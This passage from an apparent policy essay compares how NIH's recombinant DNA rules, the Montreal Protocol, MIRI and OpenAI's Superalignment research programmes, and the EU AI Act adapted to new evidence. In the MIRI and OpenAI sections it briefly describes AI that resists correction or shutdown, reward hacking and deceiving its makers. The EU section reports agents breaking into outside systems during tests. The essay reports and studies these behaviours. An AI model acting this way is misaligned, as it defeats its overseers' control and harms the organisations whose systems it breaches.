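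Turning the Falmouth consensus into new rules took another eighteen months. The RAC proposed a full rewrite in September 1977, and NIH held a public hearing and more expert meetings on viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 NIH published a new 136-page proposal, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. It then held a second hearing. Opponents had meanwhile sued NIH twice, once to block an experiment designed to measure the risk, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. In that experiment, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12. They reported in 1979 that living bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect mice.

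The December 1978 revision of the guidelines added a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before a meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee discussed the proposal in public and voted, and the director of NIH made the final decision. According to Talbot, NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months until 1982. The main steps appear in Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and in Talbot's history.

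| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for those judged safest, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers now notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for more hosts |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
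| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The same agency and committee were in charge before and after 1978, so the procedure itself probably mattered. But by then experts had also come to largely agree about K-12, and Congress had lost interest in passing a law.

Rules that are easy to rewrite can be a worse choice than rules that are hard to rewrite if there is no settled procedure for adopting the new version. In the worked example, suppose the refit costs only 1, because officials need only rewrite some assignments, but there is a 50% chance that something blocks it. The government then needs an interim benefit of 2.2 to justify committing. If the refit costs 4 but is certain to go ahead, the government needs an interim benefit of only 1.6.

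NIH also benefited from choosing guidelines over binding regulations. One of Fredrickson's reasons was that guidelines were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none passed. If one had passed and set containment levels in law, NIH might have needed a new Act each time it wanted to relax them. The drawback was narrower coverage, since the guidelines bound only researchers with federal support and companies could choose whether to follow them. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH.

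The politics also favoured loosening. The rules mainly burdened scientists, who also held most of the seats on the RAC. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. The committee did not go that far, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory. But the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected from the start that NIH should not regulate research it was paying for. That objection remains unanswered, because the RAC never had to tighten the rules sharply against researchers' wishes and nobody knows whether it could have.

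### The price of early strictness

The moratorium delayed two types of experiment for about seven months. The containment rules hindered research more. Few P4 laboratories existed, and investigators needed NIH's approval for every change to a project under way. In the DNAi interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert, a biologist, describes flying a whole laboratory's worth of materials to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment, because work on human insulin required a P4 facility. His team spent a month there and failed to make insulin in bacteria, though they might have failed elsewhere too.

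The rules probably prevented few infections, if any. Berg and Singer report that scientists did millions of experiments over the next twenty years without a documented hazard to public health, and that most of these experiments had become unregulated by 1995. People in 1976 could not have known this. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned NIH that altered organisms would escape and that nobody could then stop them, whereas governments had been able to stop production of the pesticide DDT. He was describing the kind of lasting harm for which Pindyck's model supports early limits.

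The guidelines also benefited the researchers in the interim. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents with no prior knowledge of recombinant DNA heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Without national guidelines, Cambridge and other cities might have banned the work or written incompatible rules. Fredrickson cites that risk as one reason NIH issued the guidelines before finishing its environmental review.

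### Ozone targets that governments could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which existing models had not predicted. Researchers still disagreed about the cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That month, aircraft flying from Chile were collecting the measurements that would point to chlorine.

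The first targets were a compromise. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years. Even full compliance would have left chlorine building up in the atmosphere, because CFCs last for decades.

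But the negotiators had also agreed on how to change the targets. The treaty requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The panels report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The members can then change the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list through an "adjustment". They have to seek consensus first but can fall back on a qualified majority vote. An adjustment takes effect about six months after formal notice. It binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The European Commission has a comparable power to amend the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

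Governments soon used the procedure. In London in 1990 they replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, five years after the original agreement, they brought the phase-out date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The London meeting also created a fund to pay developing countries for the cost of switching, which gave them less reason to resist.

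Adding a chemical to the list is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This became important when many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost untouched. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, many of which trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The treaty had helped create the market for them. Governments first proposed adding HFCs in 2009, adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 and brought it into force in 2019.

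In AI terms, the threat model had changed from ozone loss to warming. The members could reuse the panels, the fund and much of the reporting system, so adapting the treaty took far less work than creating a new one would have. They still needed seven years to agree, whereas the adjustments of 1990 and 1992 had each taken two or three. The designers of 1987 had made it easy to change the size and speed of the cuts because they expected to get those wrong, but they had not expected to need the treaty for a different kind of harm.

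### Design and luck

Both institutions had a standing body that could change the content of the rules, a timetable for review and a supply of evidence gathered for the purpose. The history of NIH suggests that a body able to change the rules was the hardest of these to get right. In 1976 NIH already had an expert committee and had promised revisions, and within a year it had the findings from Falmouth, but it lacked an accepted procedure for turning findings into new rules. Founders can establish such a procedure in advance, with little effort, without knowing what the evidence will show.

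Designers of AI safety institutions have less control over other conditions that made these rules easier to revise. NIH learned that the danger was smaller than it had feared, so revising its rules gave the regulated researchers what they wanted. In the ozone case the findings were bad, but a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had much to lose from a ban but could also expect to sell the replacements. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but none of them has a substitute to sell that would bring the same benefits without the risks.

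Both technologies also moved more slowly than AI. A review every four years suited chemicals that factories needed years to replace, but AI developers may release several generations of models between reviews. NIH's quarterly changes come closer to the pace AI would require, but NIH reached that pace only two and a half years after the rules took effect.

The ozone negotiators' unit of measurement gave them another advantage. They could weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of a standard CFC. That damage is the same whoever makes the chemical, and the members can correct the weights by adjustment if the science changes. AI regulators can copy the adjustment procedure, but raising or lowering a limit will not fix a rule that measures the wrong thing, which is also the weak point of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits.

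## MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team

The NIH guidelines and the ozone treaty dealt with things people were already making. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, chose its research programme before anyone could build the kind of AI its staff feared. In 2014 it committed to a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, but such a theory was of little use given how developers then built AI. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which began in 2023, had a much better idea of the AI that was coming but lasted less than a year.

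### The agent in the 2014 agenda

MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They had in mind an agent with definite goals, a model of the world and a procedure for choosing the action that best serves those goals. The designers would decide how the agent reasoned, whether they wrote its goals down or had it learn them from examples. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a smarter-than-human agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that people were using and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

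Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could rule this out, because such an agent might find plans that no tester had imagined. They wanted designers to understand mathematically what problem the agent had to solve before anyone built it. They took computer chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows what ideal play is can judge whether a shortcut approximates it sensibly. MIRI hoped to supply the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

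One gap in that foundation concerned uncertainty about logic. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In the agenda's example, a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into. Any real agent has this problem whenever it thinks about the effects of a plan or a piece of software, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory account of what probabilities it should assign.

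In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, called logical induction. They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if somebody proves it, so the share's price serves as a probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Take a long series of statements, each saying that some far-off digit of pi is a 7. If the prices stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep making money by selling shares, since only about one digit in ten is a 7. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone has computed the digits.

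The algorithm is far too slow to use, and MIRI never meant it as a component of a real AI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that he was excited about being less confused. Researchers had now written down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He expected such progress to help future developers state the alignment problem precisely, which he thought was half the work of solving it.

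### Deep learning and the bets of 2016

Soares and Fallenstein meant their agenda to apply to "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. But developers can use a theory of good reasoning only if they control how their system reasons. In deep learning, they choose the structure of a neural network and a measure of success, then run gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers in many small steps to improve its score. Nobody writes the network's goals or reasoning methods, and they are hard to find among billions of numbers, so a developer who was convinced by MIRI's decision theory would have had no obvious way to make a network follow it.

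Other researchers had started from existing machine learning systems. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues described five ways learning systems could go wrong and proposed experiments on each. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might learn to cover its camera, an example of reward hacking. It might also break a vase because its objective doesn't cover vases. Another of the five problems was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system when they can't practically check all of its work.

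Paul Christiano, one of the four colleagues, made the strategic case for this approach the same year in an essay on what he called prosaic alignment. He thought developers might reach human-level AI by extending known techniques, without any deep new insight into how intelligence works. If so, researchers already had the relevant kind of system and could start testing solutions.

OpenAI's Superalignment team also committed to a paradigm, but one that was quicker to test. An experiment on a small network can show within weeks that a proposal for safe training fails, whereas researchers may work on a theory of ideal agents for years without any evidence about whether developers can use it.

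MIRI hedged in 2016 as well. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote a second agenda for MIRI, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which included research on how to specify intended goals as objective functions. MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda "agent foundations" partly to tell the two apart (later note to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a volunteer-run reference page, MIRI cancelled the second agenda when two of its researchers left. If so, the hedge depended on too few people to offer much protection.

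### MIRI's changes of course

In 2017, MIRI's leaders responded to the success of deep learning by starting to look for a replacement. They wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and direct, because, as they argued in MIRI's 2018 statement, a very capable system built on current principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". They hired engineers to build software for testing their ideas, and they did not expect the results to match existing methods for speed or efficiency.

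MIRI's 2017 project could succeed if developers adopted a safer alternative to deep learning, or if what MIRI learned also applied to neural networks, so it did not depend on a forecast that deep learning would stall. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, most of the benefit would have to come from applying what MIRI learned to neural networks.

Neither happened. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. His assessment did not cover the 2014 agenda, since the work on agent foundations continued separately.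 It is also impossible to say how much deep learning contributed to the failure, since the project might have failed anyway.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, then announced a larger change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, while the public and policymakers had been more receptive than its staff expected. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that it should support work on safety standards.

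In June 2024 the agent foundations team also left. MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to yield significant results soon enough. By 2026 MIRI was publishing a daily digest of AI news. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists jobs, robots and privacy among the digest's subjects.

MIRI was much easier to redirect than the NRC. Bourgon's history of MIRI includes five changes of strategy since 2000, when its founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. No statute fixed its methods, and no regulated industry had invested in them. Staff bore most of the burden of redirecting it. In 2020 some left because MIRI was moving away from work "they were particularly suited for". Abram Demski, a member of the team that left in 2024, recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision itself had taken up much of his research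 time in the first half of the year.

### What kept its value

Some of the concepts in MIRI's 2014 agenda lasted. The agenda included the shutdown problem, which is to give an agent preferences that make it switch off when someone presses a button, without making it want to press the button itself or prevent others from doing so. This problem is part of a wider topic that MIRI called corrigibility, a term that people who work on neural networks still use. They can ask whether a trained system resists correction even if they accept nothing else in the agenda.

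People also moved between approaches more easily than programmes did. Christiano wrote a technical report on logical uncertainty for MIRI in 2014, two years before his essay on prosaic alignment. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His career shows that early contributors to MIRI's theory could work on other approaches, though it doesn't show that the theory was correct.

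The two research programmes seem to have produced very different amounts of lasting work. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a more ambitious push, which the comment dates to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Employees are not neutral judges of their employer, but this one had as much reason to defend the second effort as the first.

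Secrecy probably widened the gap. The agent foundations team published much of its work, but in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. Its leaders feared that an insight into alignment could also help developers build more powerful AI. MIRI defended the policy partly as a way of preserving options, since publication is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher applied the same reasoning to wilderness. But the policy also meant that when the work begun in 2017 failed, researchers elsewhere had few results to reuse and could learn little from the mistakes.

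Some people deny that deep learning made the foundational problems obsolete. Training an agent instead of designing one doesn't settle what it would mean for the agent to have the right goals, or why it should accept correction. It only makes the answers harder to check. On this view, the threat model stayed the same, and most researchers adapted to deep learning by working on easier questions. Bourgon says MIRI thinks most work in the field either doesn't address the core difficulties or assumes them away. When the agent foundations team left, one reader of MIRI's announcement asked what the time gained by a halt in AI development would be for, if not this kind of research. Another had wanted the theory to be ready for when AI could help researchers develop it.

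Defenders of agent foundations are right that the problems remain unsolved, but that doesn't show that their programme will solve them. They still need a way to apply its theorems to the networks that companies train. MIRI's leaders stopped funding the team because they doubted that anyone would find one in time. Someone who expects dangerous AI to take longer to arrive could agree with them on everything else and still fund the research.

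### Which work to do early

In 2014, the year of MIRI's agenda, the philosopher Toby Ord made an argument that also depends on how long the wait will be. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, he compared the value of an hour's work on a distant risk now with an hour's work later. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later workers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

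Three kinds of work are more valuable when done early. The first is setting the direction, since people waste more work the longer they follow a wrong one. The second is building skills, influence and efficient organisations, which are then useful for longer. The third is growth in money or recruits. Ord suggested that an hour spent on building a movement could bring in a hundred hours of later work, and that early effort on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. By these guesses, the best use of an early hour is worth a hundred times the worst.

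Ord recognised one strong reason to begin direct research early, which he called serial depth. Some work has to be done in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a tower before the ninth. He was less certain of this reason than of his other points. MIRI's case for starting in 2014 depends heavily on serial depth, because Soares believed researchers could clear up some confusions only after clearing up others. If Soares was right, a large team that started late could not make up for the lost years.

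Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A shorter wait weakens his advice because researchers can see the problem more clearly and early investments have less time to grow. By late 2023, the median estimate among MIRI researchers was nine years, according to Bourgon. Ord still expects a longer wait than many people do. In July 2026, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

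Much of MIRI's influence seems to have come through the channels that Ord recommended. Its early papers gave others a vocabulary and helped draw them into the subject, and Ord had allowed that some early research might be worth doing for that effect. Soares, however, insisted in 2018 that MIRI was aiming directly at the core problems and not trying to influence the wider field.

The 2014 agenda had almost no interim benefit, because no AI yet existed that it could have made safer. But it also had almost no power to block alternatives. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in donations in 2020 and could not stop Christiano or anyone else from working on neural networks. A research field can therefore support several narrow commitments at once, including some that will probably fail, whereas a regulator that makes a narrow commitment imposes it on everyone.

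### OpenAI's promised fifth

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team the goal of solving the core technical problems of alignment within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. Over the four years, work on the problem would get 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by the date of the announcement.

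OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work on aligning more capable systems. The team would first have to align this automated researcher. It would do this by using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to evaluate alone, and by searching automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside the network. To test these methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them.

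In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had taken the opposite view of delegation, choosing topics they thought people could not safely hand over to machines. They worried that an AI with reasons to deceive its makers could corrupt the research meant to correct it. OpenAI hoped to avoid this by starting with a system weak enough for people to check.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips and that it never came close to receiving the promised share of compute. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

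The promise was easy to break because it was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also referred to a fixed stock of compute, so if OpenAI's total had grown fourfold, the promised amount would have been 5% of the new total. The team's actual allocation came from an ordinary budget that managers reviewed every quarter.

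The team also depended on one person, Sutskever, who voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its share. One said the problem had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by stressing rigorous tests and tight feedback on real models. Kahn read this as a move away from theoretical work on future systems, so a change in strategy may also have contributed.

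The team's technical expectations have held up better. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave the same problem to agents running its model Claude, and reported the results in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Scores run from 0, if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 1, if it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of work on the best existing methods. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

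That result has limits. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents were also pursuing a numerical score, while Anthropic expects people to keep working on the vaguer problems that most need human judgement, which would include most of MIRI's. But the approach has since spread to other tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and flattery. AI now does a growing share of research, including alignment research, as the Superalignment team had planned.

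So the team failed because OpenAI's promise of compute was too easy to drop, not because the team expected the wrong kind of AI. The NRC had the opposite problem, since it had made its rules too hard to change. A company can move compute from safety research to a product within a day. That flexibility has option value for the company, but it endangered the team because the people who could reassign the chips had other uses for them. OpenAI could have promised a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and given someone outside the product side the power to enforce it, without tying the team to any particular theory of alignment.

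## The EU AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to change than a company's compute budget, because amending it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It binds every company that supplies AI in any of the EU's 27 countries. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 with single-purpose AI systems in mind. Before legislators had finished it, companies were selling models that could do thousands of tasks.

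### Duties that depend on a system's purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" systems. These included AI safety components in products the EU already regulated, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Almost all other uses faced no new requirements.

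The proposed AI Act's duties for high-risk systems came from EU product safety law, which sets out in general terms what a safe product must achieve. The manufacturer checks the product against those requirements, keeps technical records and attaches a CE mark before first supplying it on the EU market. Standards bodies work out the technical details, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. Under the proposal, the provider of a high-risk AI system would have to manage risks, check its training data, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The suitable level depended on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider stated in its own instructions and advertising.

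The EU had reasons to move early. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions the danger that separate national rules would split the single market. According to *The European Union’s AI Act*, the EU also wanted to be the first to set rules for the rest of the world, an advantage known as the Brussels effect.

A program that ranks job applicants fits this kind of law well. Its maker knows who will use it and on whom, so it can test whether the program marks women down and warn employers about what it cannot judge. A large language model can rank the same applicants if an employer pastes in their CVs, but it can also translate a contract, write software or explain a prescription. Its developer has no single purpose to state, and if it states none, the high-risk duties don't apply to the model even though employers use it for hiring. If the law instead counts every possible use,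 the developer has to assess the model for hiring, credit, exams, border control and every other high-risk use, without knowing who will use it or how. Legislators could not solve this by rewriting one definition, because so many of the duties referred to the intended purpose. The NRC had the same difficulty with "reactor coolant pressure boundary".

The Commission could have foreseen the problem. In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could do many language tasks from a short written instruction.

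### A separate chapter for general-purpose models

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, were the first to try to deal with general-purpose AI. A Council draft of November 2021 largely exempted it and put the duties on whoever adapted it for a regulated use. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 was stricter. A general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would specify later. But a provider could avoid this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it had no good reason to expect misuse. The rules therefore still depended on a system's purpose, and developers still had a large say in defining it.

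OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the public reaction made general-purpose models a central issue in its debate. In June 2023 Parliament voted to place duties on the models' developers, regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped their young companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha would compete with American developers. The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023.

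Under that compromise, the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which it defines by what they can do. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but only as an example, so a model trained in another way can still qualify. All developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models may also pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

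Legislators kept the old structure and put the new chapter beside it, as the NRC later did with Part 50 and Part 53. The two fit together badly in places. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can become the legal provider of a high-risk system without knowing how it was trained. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the Council's from 2022, and the 2026 amendments, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keep it.

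The Act left the details of the new duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show that it complies in another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. Like NIH's guidelines, the code can change without a new law.

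| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 0 |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on the models themselves | 6 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a separate chapter | 12 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| July 2025 | Commission publishes the code of practice, two months late | 31 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 32 |
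| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 44 |
| August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | 56 |

So the EU changed its law within two years but needed almost four to be able to enforce the change.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. During the first year of the duties, it depended on providers' cooperation. In May 2026 the Commission wanted to be able to examine Anthropic's Mythos model, but its spokesman could only promise that it would get access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

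Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model directly, if necessary with access to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk legally binding, a method that Christoph compares to settlements in competition law. Binding offers let the Office set duties for one unusual model without waiting for an amendment to the Act.

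The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers.

In May 2024 the Commission planned an office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The office reached that size, but most of its staff work on areas other than AI safety, such as research funding and international relations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament in 2026 that just over 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act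 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. That unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 staff between them, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

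Money is only part of the difficulty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had attracted some strong researchers but had not filled its leading technical posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

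The Office also has to work with another idea from product safety law, that duties begin when a company places a product on the market. The Act therefore exempts research, testing and development of models before that point. This suits toys, which rarely hurt anyone outside the factory before they go on sale. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office asked both companies for information, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applied at all. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, said it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends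 Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had earlier examined a related question, whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, and set out legal arguments on both sides. Legislators had stopped using intended purpose as the test for general-purpose models, but they still assumed that danger begins when a product goes on sale.

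### The Digital Omnibus

While the rules for general-purpose models were coming into effect, the EU postponed the main duties in the original part of the Act, which apply to high-risk AI. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

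Its preamble cites delays in finishing standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The standards bodies had been due to finish in April 2025. Without standards, each company had to decide for itself what "accurate" or "robust" meant for its product, and might have to start again when a standard appeared. Member states were also due to tell the Commission by August 2025 which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

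Industry had also been pressing for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a postponement in November. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents the postponement as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens on business. The Commission wanted the start of the duties to depend on when standards and other support became available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The standards may not be ready by then, but a conditional date would have given companies that help write standards a reason to delay them.

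The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of exempt systems.

Parliament and the Council also used the Omnibus to add a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a system if making such images is its intended purpose, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be covered even if its developer never advertised it for this use. Legislators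 extended the purpose test instead of writing a separate chapter, which was easier because they could describe the harm exactly.

Technical change explains the chapter on general-purpose models and this wider test for image generators, although GPT-3 had already posed the same legal problem as ChatGPT, and what changed in 2023 was public attention. Technical change explains much less of the postponement. Most of the delayed duties concern products such as hiring tools and medical devices, for which a law based on purpose still works, and the member states would have needed enforcement authorities for any kind of AI. Technical change may partly explain why the standards were late, since engineers have few settled ways to measure the robustness of a neural network. But the preamble does not say that the requirements had become obsolete, and the Commission called its amendments technical adjustments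 to rules already agreed.

### What starting early cost and gained

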